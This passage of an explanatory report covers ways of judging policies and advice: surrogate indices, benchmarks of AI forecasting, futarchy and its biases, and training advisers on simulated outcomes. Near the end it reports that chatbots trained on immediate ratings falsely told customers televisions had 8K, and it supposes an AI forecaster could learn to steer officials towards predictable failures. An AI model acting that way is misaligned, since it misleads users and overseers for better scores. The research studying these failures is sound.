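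Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a public library of indices that lists, for each long-run outcome, the smallest set of early outcomes that has matched the true effects in several studies. For job training, the entry might be six quarters of employment and earnings data. Later evaluators could then avoid much of the waiting, although someone has to wait the full period before each entry can be added.

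Researchers could not record whether people lived good lives, however long they waited. The first step of the calculation needs a value of Y for everyone in the reference dataset, and there is no agreed way to assign one for this outcome. A researcher could use people's reported life satisfaction at 60, but the calculation would then estimate the programme's effect on that report.

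## How well AI forecasts the effects of policies

An official can give a language model a description of a policy nobody has tried and get a forecast within minutes, whereas a surrogate index needs records of people whose long-run outcomes are already known. The model's forecast may not be trustworthy, though. Much of the evidence on how well language models forecast comes from single events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting, rather than from the effects of policies.

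### The claim of parity with superforecasters

The best-known test is ForecastBench, on which AI systems give probabilities for events that have not happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, compares them with *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Each round has 500 questions, half of each type:

- *Dataset questions* come from templates that a program fills in from regularly updated statistics, such as economic series and share prices.
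- *Market questions* come from websites where people bet on events or publish forecasts of them.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The Institute considers market questions the better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events, while a system can answer many dataset questions by looking up how often something has happened.

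"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The test for Cassi's system gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that two equally accurate forecasters would differ by at least this much about 41% of the time by chance. The result is compatible with the system being equally skilled, somewhat better or somewhat worse. The Institute noted that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

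The human forecasts are also old. Thirty-nine superforecasters made them in a single round in July 2024, and the AI systems have mostly answered later questions. To compare the two groups, the Institute has to estimate how hard each question was, and it acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had apparently not published any results by November.

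Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the claim more broadly. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific enough to assess. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas teams who discuss a question and revise their answers do better. This is a good reason not to conclude that AI matches the superforecasting that clients buy. But the Institute used the median of many superforecasters' forecasts, and a group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members.

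Good Judgment also complains that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. In an earlier post, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it noted that the questions resolved so far leaned towards short horizons and topics with plenty of data. Early results inevitably favour short horizons, because forecasts can't be scored until the event has happened. The Institute's preliminary leaderboard, where 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters in July, typically lists a system about ten days after it submits its forecasts.

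More evidence from 2026 suggests that the best systems are close to the best people over periods of weeks or months. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. All the tournament's questions had resolved by that month. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, had warned in August that recent tournament successes were more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head comparisons.

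### The market price in the prompt

One of Good Judgment's objections is that AI systems may be copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which is itself a good forecast. Predictions by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions to test whether forecasting systems add information beyond the market price. On the benchmark's index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Resubmitting the market price would score 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, but 442 of the 527 entries tested did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, some of which would look significant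 by luck.

Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks it is fair to drop the correction for these two because other people had singled them out before he ran his tests. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's point of comparison. The Institute singled out Cassi's system because it was leading the same table, so it may have been chosen partly through luck.

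The market price matters more for forecasting the effects of policies than for comparing AI with human forecasters. Simple models run by the Institute scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time. Cassi's system has search tools that these models lack, so its score would probably fall by less. But officials considering a new reading programme will rarely find a market price for its effects, so a score earned with a price in the prompt may overstate how well the system would forecast them.

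### From events to effects

An official considering a hiring subsidy needs to know how much lower unemployment would be with it than without it, but only one of those two futures will happen. An ordinary forecast of unemployment doesn't isolate the subsidy's effect. A *conditional forecast*, which predicts an outcome given that a certain action is taken, comes closer, though it can still mislead about what the action causes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post based on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier. The experts there thought the systems had improved but still trailed top superforecasters.

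Randomised trials are a better test of AI forecasts. The control group shows what happened without the treatment, so researchers can directly score a forecast of the treatment's effect.

### Vivalt's test on new trials

Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, asked language models to forecast the results of economics studies that became public after the models' training data ended. The models had no internet access, but they received the studies' *pre-registrations*, which researchers file before they see their results to describe the treatment, the participants and the outcomes they will measure. Of the 39 studies she began with, 37 were randomised.

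The test had four steps:

1. One language model wrote forecasting questions from each pre-registration, without seeing the finished paper, and a second model reviewed them. An example is how many percentage points a new pricing scheme would add to the share of a shop's visitors who buy something.
2. The models being tested forecast each effect, giving an average and a range.
3. A separate process extracted the results from the papers and matched them to the questions.
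4. Vivalt converted effects and forecasts into standard deviations, a common unit based on how much an outcome varies between people, and compared them.

The first step produced 14,103 questions, but most did not clearly match a published result. After screening, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was trained on data up to the end of April 2026, so Vivalt judged it only on the 862 questions from the 21 papers released from May onwards.

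Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. That is about 0.8 points on a test where pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, or about 2.7 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that half of people experience. The mean error was larger, at 0.098 standard deviations, because some forecasts were far off.

Most of the effects were small, so these small errors are more informative when compared with those of simple guesses. One such guess, the average effect in all the other papers, had a median error of 0.082. The table compares squared errors, which penalise large misses more heavily.

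| Forecast | Mean squared error (862 questions) | With sampling noise removed (538 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, every time | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

The last column corrects for the fact that a trial only estimates the true effect. If the estimate's standard error is 0.1, even a forecaster who knew the true effect would have an expected squared error of 0.1² = 0.01. Vivalt therefore subtracts the squared standard error wherever she can recover it. Astra's error is 39% lower than that of the other-papers average before this correction and 55% lower after it.

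That average is a weak baseline because it ignores what the treatment is. For a stronger one, Vivalt used her older collection of development studies and predicted each result by pooling other studies of the same kind of programme, such as studies of how cash transfers affect school enrolment. The median error was 0.093. However, effects in that collection were larger than the new ones, and once she rescaled them to match, the gap between pooling and Astra was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12).

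An official also needs to know when a forecast is unreliable. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the effect between 75% and 83% of the time, while GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained it only 65% of the time. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so the width of a range gave some indication of how far off the forecast would be.

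Two papers, one on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and one on how nursing homes select their residents, supply 594 of the 862 questions, so the sample is narrower than its size suggests. Vivalt weights each paper equally when calculating squared error, which keeps these two from dominating, but the evidence on Astra then rests on 21 studies. The error stays between 0.018 and 0.022 whichever study is left out. She also notes that studies with detailed pre-registrations may be the easiest to forecast, and the models tended to do better when the descriptions were longer. They may therefore do worse with a minister's two-page outline of a new policy, which would contain much less detail.

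### When the model may already know the answer

If a model's training data include a study's results, the model is recalling them rather than forecasting. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this *parametric leakage* in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. They distinguish it from *feature leakage*, where the material supplied with the question contains information from after the forecast date.

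Using only recent papers reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, because researchers present findings at seminars, on their websites and to journalists long before a paper appears. Vivalt excluded any paper for which she found such a disclosure. She also asked the models to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none from the papers she kept but some from papers she had already excluded, so asking could detect some leakage. Finally, she removed the papers each model had forecast best, assuming that leakage would show up there. The models still beat the other-papers average with about half the sample removed.

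Some pre-registrations included pilot results. The nursing-home plan reported racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points in how homes responded to a pilot, and the Brazilian plan also reported pilot findings. An official might have a pilot to consult too, but having one makes the task easier than forecasting something nobody has tried. Excluding the papers that supplied pilot findings leaves 251 of Astra's 862 questions. Astra's mean squared error on these is 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the other-papers average, so the pilots do not explain its advantage.

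### Comparison with human experts

Vivalt did not ask people to forecast the same results. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's forecasts with people's, using 70 survey experiments that measured 469 effects among 119,330 participants in nationally representative samples of Americans. The researchers had GPT-4 play many different respondents rather than forecast the effect directly. It answered as people who had seen one version of the survey material and as people who had seen another, and the difference between the average answers was the forecast.

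The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that were not public before the model's training data ended. In a second collection of 15 very large experiments with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but comparable to those for pooled expert forecasts.

The forecasts also systematically overestimated the size of effects, which a correlation does not measure. If three programmes raise attendance by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model forecasts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every forecast is double the true effect. The model would help an official choose which programme to try first, but relying on it to decide whether any of them is worth its cost could waste a lot of money.

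*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 human forecasts of 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The forecasters also overestimated effects on average, although the average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the particular field did not help, and people who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists' predictions were consistently no better than those of simple rules, and often worse.

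Matching the experts is therefore a modest achievement in this field. It may still be useful, because officials seldom have 50 experts to average, and many decisions are based on one adviser's hunch. Vivalt similarly argues that when there is no trial to consult, AI forecasts only need to improve on human forecasts.

Models may be worse at forecasting how a policy's effects differ between people than at forecasting its average effect. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, the cases where one factor changes the effect of another. In Moving to Opportunity, the most important finding about earnings was that the voucher's effect depended on the child's age. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

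### How little of this concerns the long run

Hardly any of these forecasts concern outcomes that appear many years after a decision. The superforecasters made their ForecastBench predictions in July 2024, so the comparison published two years later could only include outcomes up to two years away. Survey experiments usually record people's answers within minutes of their reading something. Vivalt does not report accuracy by horizon, but the longest period mentioned in any of her 36 papers' titles is two years, for a school experiment that supplies 2 of Astra's 862 questions. Many of the others concern purchases, survey answers or replies to enquiries.

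The evidence therefore supports using AI to forecast the short-run effects of well-described programmes, at least where the alternative is an informal guess. It provides almost no direct support for forecasts of long-run effects, such as a preschool's effect on its pupils' earnings at 30. It also doesn't cover outcomes that have no agreed measure. One of Vivalt's papers studies loneliness, but forecasting its results means predicting answers to a questionnaire.

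Skill over short periods might carry over to longer ones, but there are reasons to expect it to weaken. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Greater skill therefore extended the useful range by eight months, which is far short of 25 years. Published research also reports short-run effects far more often than long-run ones, so a model trained on it presumably had few examples of effects that fade, as in GAIN, or appear late, as in Moving to Opportunity.

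Long-run forecasts are hard to test because of leakage, which occurs when a model's training data includes the outcome it is asked to forecast. A human forecaster can practise on old decisions whose outcomes she has never looked up, but current language models have probably been trained on text about Moving to Opportunity. A correct forecast of the younger children's earnings would therefore prove very little, even if someone instructed the model to answer as if it were 1998. Developers could train a model only on text written before 1998, but they would have much less text to use, and the model's forecasts might not show how well current models can forecast.

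A more practical approach would be to apply Vivalt's method to new follow-ups of old trials. If researchers are about to publish the earnings of people who took part in a trial 25 years ago, a model can forecast the result now, and they can score the forecast within months. Giving the model the trial's early results would be fair, because an official would have them too, and researchers could put the same results into a surrogate index for comparison. Such follow-ups are rare, so collecting enough of them to measure accuracy would take years. Researchers could instead record forecasts today and wait for the outcomes. For example, a model could forecast how much the children from Tennessee's pre-kindergarten trial will earn at 30. Researchers could check the answer in about ten years, but the model would probably be out of use by then.

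## Why a good forecast is not yet an evaluation of a decision

An official with an accurate forecaster still needs a way to turn forecasts into decisions. One way is to ask how things will go if the government adopts a policy and how they will go if it doesn't, then pick the option with the better forecast. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) proposed running a whole government this way, a system he called *futarchy*.

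In Hanson's system, elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, called GDP+, and manage its calculation after the fact. Speculators would bet on what GDP+ will be with and without each proposed policy. A policy would become law whenever the betting odds implied that it would raise expected welfare.

Hanson's *Futarchy* suggests *called-off bets* as one way to get the conditional forecasts. Suppose a contract pays $1 if unemployment is below 5% in two years, but only if the government adopts a hiring subsidy. If it doesn't, buyers get their money back. A price of 60 cents suggests that traders see a 60% chance of unemployment below 5% if the government adopts the subsidy. A second contract, which counts only if the government does not adopt the subsidy, gives the forecast for that case.

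Hanson argues for betting because of the incentives it creates. Expert advisers lose little when they are wrong, while traders who know less than they think lose money until they stop trading. He also cites successful markets, such as orange juice futures, which improved on government weather forecasts. AI forecasters might replace the traders at much lower cost, but the main difficulties with futarchy would remain because they don't depend on the forecasters' skill.

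### A helpful policy that looks harmful

A conditional forecast describes what to expect on learning that the government adopted a policy, but an official deciding whether to adopt it needs to know what adopting it would cause. Statisticians write the first as P(good outcome | adopted) and the second as P(good outcome | do(adopt)). Dynomight's blog post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels of it are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only slightly, if at all.

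The difference can reverse the advice. Say strong and weak economies are equally likely, and the government adopts the hiring subsidy in 20% of strong economies and 80% of weak ones. The subsidy raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 90% in a strong economy, and from 30% to 40% in a weak one. Over 200 such decisions, we would expect:

| | Adopted | Good outcomes | Not adopted | Good outcomes |
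|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong economy** | 20 | 18 | 80 | 64 |
| **Weak economy** | 80 | 32 | 20 | 6 |
| **Total** | 100 | 50 | 100 | 70 |

The chance of a good outcome is 50% given adoption and 70% given none, so choosing by these forecasts would mean rejecting a subsidy that improves the odds in either economy. If the government adopted the subsidy regardless of the economy, the chance would be (90% + 40%) ÷ 2 = 65%, and if it never did, (80% + 30%) ÷ 2 = 55%. The subsidy therefore raises the chance by 10 points, but it appears to lower it by 20 because most adoptions happen in weak economies.

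Better forecasting would not help, because 50% and 70% are the correct answers to the conditional questions. A forecaster who reported 65% and 55% would give the official the numbers she needs, but would raise the forecaster's own expected Brier penalty by 0.15² = 0.0225 on each question. A high score on conditional questions is therefore not evidence that an AI system can judge policies.

The distortion arises because the government knows something about the economy that the forecasters don't. If everyone knew the economy was weak, the forecasts would be 40% with the subsidy and 30% without it, which would favour adoption. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* compares the problem to confounding in medical studies, where a common cause makes two things occur together even though neither causes the other.

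### When the price makes the decision

Hanson accepts that this can happen, and had already listed "decision selection bias" as a potential problem in his slides *Conditional Markets*. In *Decision Selection Bias* he argues that the bias appears only when the decision depends on information that prices don't reflect. He proposes to let the price determine the decision, or to let officials with inside information trade, and to announce clearly when the decision will come. He gives an example in which the bias reverses the advice on whether to dismiss a chief executive, but he designed it as a worst case and thinks such reversals are rare.

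Dynomight objects that the bias remains even when the price makes the decision. In one example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and otherwise always lands tails. People trade a contract on each coin, and the organisers flip the coin whose contract has the higher price. That contract pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and holders of the other contract get a refund.

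Coin A is slightly better. But suppose traders expect to learn the truth about B before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and buyers will get their money back. Traders who buy B below $1 can then make a profit without risking a loss, so they will pay far more than 59 cents for it.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment and revealed B's nature a day before the close. Traders had bid B well above A, as Dynomight predicted. But Dynomight accepts that the closing prices were right, because by then everyone knew which kind of coin B was. Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only when traders set a price, then new information arrives, and then someone decides. He thinks a real futarchy could avoid that sequence.

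Dynomight has a version in which the inflated price does make the decision. Each day, the organisers are equally likely to reveal B's nature or to close the market at once. If traders expect a sudden close to lead to a flip of B, they break even at the price p where

(0.59 − p) + 0.59 × (1 − p) = 0,

which is about 74 cents. The first term is the average gain from a sudden close, and the second is the gain from a revelation, after which buyers either win or get a refund. By the same formula, a trick coin with only a 45% chance of being all heads would sell for about 62 cents and beat the better coin.

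To address this, Hanson proposes holding a separate market just before each moment when a decision is possible, with waiting as a third option. That seems right in principle, but it requires a government to act immediately and on the price alone. Officials would probably treat AI forecasts as advice and then decide using briefings that the AI was not given, which would recreate the conditions of the subsidy example.

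Random decisions can also remove the bias. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a futarchy would otherwise accept, because randomly refusing a good change does less harm than making a bad one. In the subsidy example, the economy is weak in 80% of the cases where the government wants to adopt the subsidy. The chance of a good outcome after a random rejection is then 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%. The chance after adoption is 50%, so the comparison gives the true gain of 10 points.

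However, a reader of Hanson's post pointed out that this works only if random rejections have a separate forecast. If random rejections are mixed in with ordinary ones, the chance of a good outcome without the subsidy falls only from 70% to about 69%. Mixing would matter less in the system Hanson has in mind, where a proposal that is clearly about to pass can fail only at random.

An official can also ask an AI model to forecast a policy's causal effect directly. A bet has to be settled on an outcome that happens, but a model can learn about causal effects from randomised trials. Vivalt's test scored forecasts of such effects. It is uncertain how well skill at these forecasts would carry over to policies that no government would assign at random.

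### The option nobody chose

Asking for causal forecasts, even in good faith, can give the forecaster a reason to lie. Officials can observe how the policy they chose turned out, but not how the alternatives would have turned out, so they can't score the forecasts for the alternatives.

Suppose an expert privately thinks that a training scheme has a 60% chance of success and a hiring subsidy has a 10% chance. Officials will choose whichever gets the higher forecast and pay her according to her Brier score. If she tells the truth, they choose training, and her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she claims that training has only a 5% chance, they choose the subsidy, and her honest 10% forecast for it brings an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Nobody tries the training scheme, so her false forecast for it is never scored. She does better by steering the government towards a policy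 with a 90% chance of failing, because its outcome is easier to predict.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that this problem is general. When officials always take the action with the highest forecast, no scoring rule that treats successes and failures symmetrically, as the Brier score does, gives an expert good incentives. Othman and Sandholm constructed an unusual rule that works for a single expert, but found that when several people trade in turn with an automated market maker, a trader can always benefit from exaggerating.

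Training could push an AI forecaster in the same direction if its forecasts determined which policies went ahead and its reward depended only on how those policies turned out. Forecasts that happened to steer officials towards predictable failures would earn better scores, so training would make them more common even if the system had no intention to deceive.

Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues found a way to restore truthful incentives, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes. Officials choose at random, giving every action some chance, and the score takes account of how likely the chosen action was. Suppose they take the favourite 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time, and divide the penalty by the probability of whichever they took. The expert's expected penalty is then

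0.95 × (penalty for favourite ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × (penalty for other ÷ 0.05),

which is simply the sum of the two penalties. Her forecasts no longer affect how much each option counts. Telling the truth now costs her 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, while the lie about training costs about 0.63.

To keep forecasts honest, officials must sometimes choose an option they expect to be worse, which in the example lowers the average chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. They could choose the worse option less often, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose officials to large worst-case losses. If the worse option had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen, the reward for a forecast about it would be multiplied by 1,000 whenever it was chosen. A government might accept this randomness when choosing between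 two tax reminder letters, but it would be unlikely to accept it when deciding whether to close a hospital.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can also affect the outcome by changing how people behave. Suppose hospitals have an 80% chance of overflowing this winter if nobody issues a warning. For each percentage point of risk in the published forecast, people cut back on seeing friends enough to lower the real risk by 0.6 points. If the forecaster publishes 80%, the risk falls to 80 − 0.6 × 80 = 32%, and the forecast looks much too high. The only forecast that matches the resulting risk is 50%, because 80 − 0.6 × 50 = 50.

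The 80% forecast does more good, but the 50% forecast has a better expected Brier score (0.25 instead of about 0.45, where lower is better). An evaluator trained only for accuracy would therefore learn to give the less useful warning. Officials could avoid this by asking what would happen if nobody published a forecast, but they couldn't check the answer once a forecast was published.

Some forecasts come true because people act on them. If depositors withdraw their money whenever the forecast chance of a bank's failure is above 50%, forecasts of 5% and 95% might both be accurate. Both have an expected penalty of 0.0475, so the scoring rule doesn't favor the one that keeps the bank open. Tests such as ForecastBench are unlikely to reveal either problem, because few people act on forecasts submitted to a benchmark.

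### An epidemic model tested on the policies France adopted

Epidemics are an especially hard case, because people and governments both react to the disease and nobody sees what a different policy would have done. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, tried to forecast those reactions for COVID-19 in France. Their system repeats three steps for each week:

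1. A language model reads diaries of the contacts people had on an ordinary day before the pandemic, along with current restrictions and the state of the epidemic. It decides which contacts each person would keep.
2. A program combines these choices into a table of how often each age group meets the others.
3. An epidemic model uses the table to project hospital admissions, which go back to the language model for the following week.

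They tested forecasts of up to four weeks from 13 starting points in autumn 2020. The system's average error score was 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the same epidemic model using contacts estimated from mobility data. For these forecasts, they assumed that restrictions would stay the same, and the largest errors came just before France's second lockdown.

To evaluate policies, Mao and colleagues then told the system which restrictions France later imposed but hid the admissions that followed. The average error was 2.8% after one week and 21.7% after four. They also gave it restrictions France did not impose. Keeping the late-October measures instead of locking down led to 45.8% more projected admissions over four weeks. When the lockdown was about to ease, closing schools reduced projected admissions by 11.4%, and delaying the easing by a week reduced them by 5.3%.

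Nobody can check these alternative projections against real admissions. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their test on the actual policies is evidence that the system is capable in general, but doesn't show that its estimate of any particular counterfactual effect is accurate. The test is still somewhat useful, because a system that badly misjudged how people would respond to the lockdown would probably have got November's admissions wrong.

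But a model can also match the total for the wrong reasons. One comparison version assumed that people kept all their pre-pandemic contacts. After the researchers adjusted overall transmission to fit the data, its estimate came within about 2% of total admissions, but it overestimated admissions among working-age adults by 24% and underestimated those among people aged 65 and over by about 10%. A model with this flaw could pass a test on total admissions and still be a poor guide to closing schools, which mostly affects contacts among the young.

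Some projected differences between policies are also smaller than the 21.7% error after four weeks. Part of that error probably cancels when the same model projects both policies, but the data from France cannot show how much. Mao and colleagues also could not rule out that the language models had learned about the pandemic in training, although they hid the dates and the disease's name and found that giving the models more or fewer clues made little difference.

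### What a resolution date leaves out

Even a perfect causal forecast is only as useful as the outcome it predicts. Hanson thinks GDP may be a good enough measure for futarchy, and that representatives could improve on it by including happiness, health, inequality, leisure and the environment. He argues that it isn't very hard to tell rich and satisfied nations from poor and miserable ones in hindsight. That is plausible for comparisons between countries, but a single policy usually makes a much smaller difference. Its effect on something the measure omits, such as trust between neighbours, could easily outweigh its effect on everything the measure includes.

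Bets also have to *resolve*, meaning that on some date someone applies a stated rule to recorded data and pays the winners. Anything not recorded by then is left out of the decision. If bets on Moving to Opportunity had resolved after seven years, most of the children's later earnings would not have counted.

Measuring outcomes at a later date would include more of the decision's effects, but would make the forecasts harder to trust. In *Hewitt on Futarchy*, Hanson quotes the critic Paul Hewitt, who doubts that traders at the time of the decision could accurately forecast a welfare measure based on 20 or more years of future statistics.

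AI forecasters also need questions whose answers are already known. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combined forecasts from language models with existing ones from markets, crowds and statistical models. After calibration, the best language model had a Brier penalty about 25% higher than the existing forecasts, yet the combination beat those forecasts by 3.35%. The method uses resolved questions to set the weight of each source, and it gives the language models no weight until at least 150 questions have resolved. Questions about elections or interest rates can resolve fairly quickly, but getting enough answers about effects that take 25 years to appear would take at least 25 years.

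Waiting longer to measure an outcome does not help if there is no agreed way to measure it. If representatives added a happiness survey to GDP+, a policy that raised survey scores without improving anyone's life could become law.

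## Judging advice by its results instead of by satisfaction

Researchers can follow up personal advice more easily than a national policy. Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy, or whether to confront her sister, often finds out within weeks how it went, and a researcher can ask her. But the same piece of advice can get three different verdicts:

- *Satisfaction at the time* is how the person rates the advice when the conversation ends.
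- *Satisfaction after the consequences* is how she rates it once she has acted on it and seen what happened.
- *Actual benefit* is how much better off she is than she would have been without the advice.

Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, and she buys it and rates the chat five stars. She might change that to one star if she later discovers that the television is only 4K. If she never checks, she may stay satisfied even though she overpaid.

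Expert ratings can also come too early to reflect results. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which reports two studies with 210 participants, experts ranked advice from language models above the most upvoted advice on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness. However, they were judging how effective the advice looked, which may differ from how well it would work.

### Why behaviour can mislead

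A company could ignore ratings and measure what people do, such as how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how this approach can fail even when the company only wants to make its users happy. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees a guest eat nearly all the chips. The host refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away.

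In the model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as videos. Her impulsive side carries on whenever an item tempts it, and otherwise her thoughtful side decides whether to stop. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of an item to her thoughtful side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that her thoughtful side wants another.
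- p is the chance that an item tempts her impulsive side to continue.

If she visits at all, then on average

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items she wanted to see, and the second covers those she sees after she would have liked to stop. She stays away if the expected benefit is negative. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the formulas give:

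| Content | q | p | Average items per session | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More tempting | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 |
| As tempting as she will tolerate | 0.75 | 0.67 | 6 | 0 |

Sessions grow from four items to five whether the content becomes more interesting or only more tempting, so a company that measures only session length can't tell which happened. If the company keeps making the content more tempting, sessions lengthen until the user's benefit reaches zero, and then the user suddenly quits. But Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more tempting. In that case, session length and benefit can rise together up to a point.

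The model treats the preferences of the user's thoughtful side as her real ones, which is an assumption about what matters. It also assumes that she can accurately estimate how much she will get out of a visit, which is doubtful for advice because a bad adviser can give her false expectations.

### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of false expectations. In RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings, raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it. To rate advice, they have to predict how following it would turn out, and the advice itself influences their prediction. A model can therefore earn a better rating by making raters too optimistic.

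Their alternative, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, delays the rating:

1. A user asks the adviser for help and receives advice.
2. The user acts, for example by buying a television.
3. A language model simulates what happens next.
4. A rater sees the simulated outcome and only then rates the advice.
5. Training shifts the adviser towards advice that earned better ratings.

The simulation avoids a long wait, and nobody has to suffer the results of bad advice.

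The *foresight value* of a conversation is the benefit the person expects afterwards, given what she now believes. Its *hindsight value* is the benefit she can expect according to the simulator's beliefs about the world. If s is the state of the world, z is her state of mind after the conversation and U is her expected benefit given both, then

foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from *her* beliefs, which depend on z

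hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the *simulator's* beliefs.

Her state of mind affects U in both cases because it affects what she does, but it affects beliefs about the world only in the foresight value.

Suppose a customer gains 1 from buying a television with 8K, loses 1 from buying one without it, and gets 0 if she buys nothing. One television has a 10% chance of having 8K. If the adviser tells her this, she doesn't buy it, and both the foresight value (what she expects to gain) and the hindsight value (what she actually gains on average) are 0. If the adviser convinces her that the chance is 90%, she buys it. The foresight value is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Exaggerating the chance would therefore raise the adviser's rating if ratings were based on foresight and lower it if they were based on hindsight.

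This is why Liang and colleagues claim that the adviser gains nothing by distorting expectations. A lie can change what the customer does, but not the simulator's prediction of how a given purchase will turn out. The claim holds only if the simulation doesn't depend on what the adviser said, which developers can arrange by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Otherwise the simulator might treat the false claim about 8K as true and wrongly predict that the customer will be delighted.

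### The shopping, restaurant and course experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation involved three options, and the chatbot could see a table of their features that the user could not. The chatbots were small language models (Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B). In the main experiments, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the rater and the simulator. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations.

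They measured true utility as follows:

- 0 if the user chose nothing
- −1 if the chosen option failed to meet the user's requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user paid

Someone who paid $1,000 for an 8K television when another was available for $800 would therefore score 0.8.

When the raters judged advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. In the shopping test, utility ended up below zero, so users would have been better off buying nothing. One chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K when neither did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the chatbot trained on those ratings correctly told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K. The restaurant and course tests showed the same contrast.

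The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the shopping chatbots, half with each version. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
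|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the time (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
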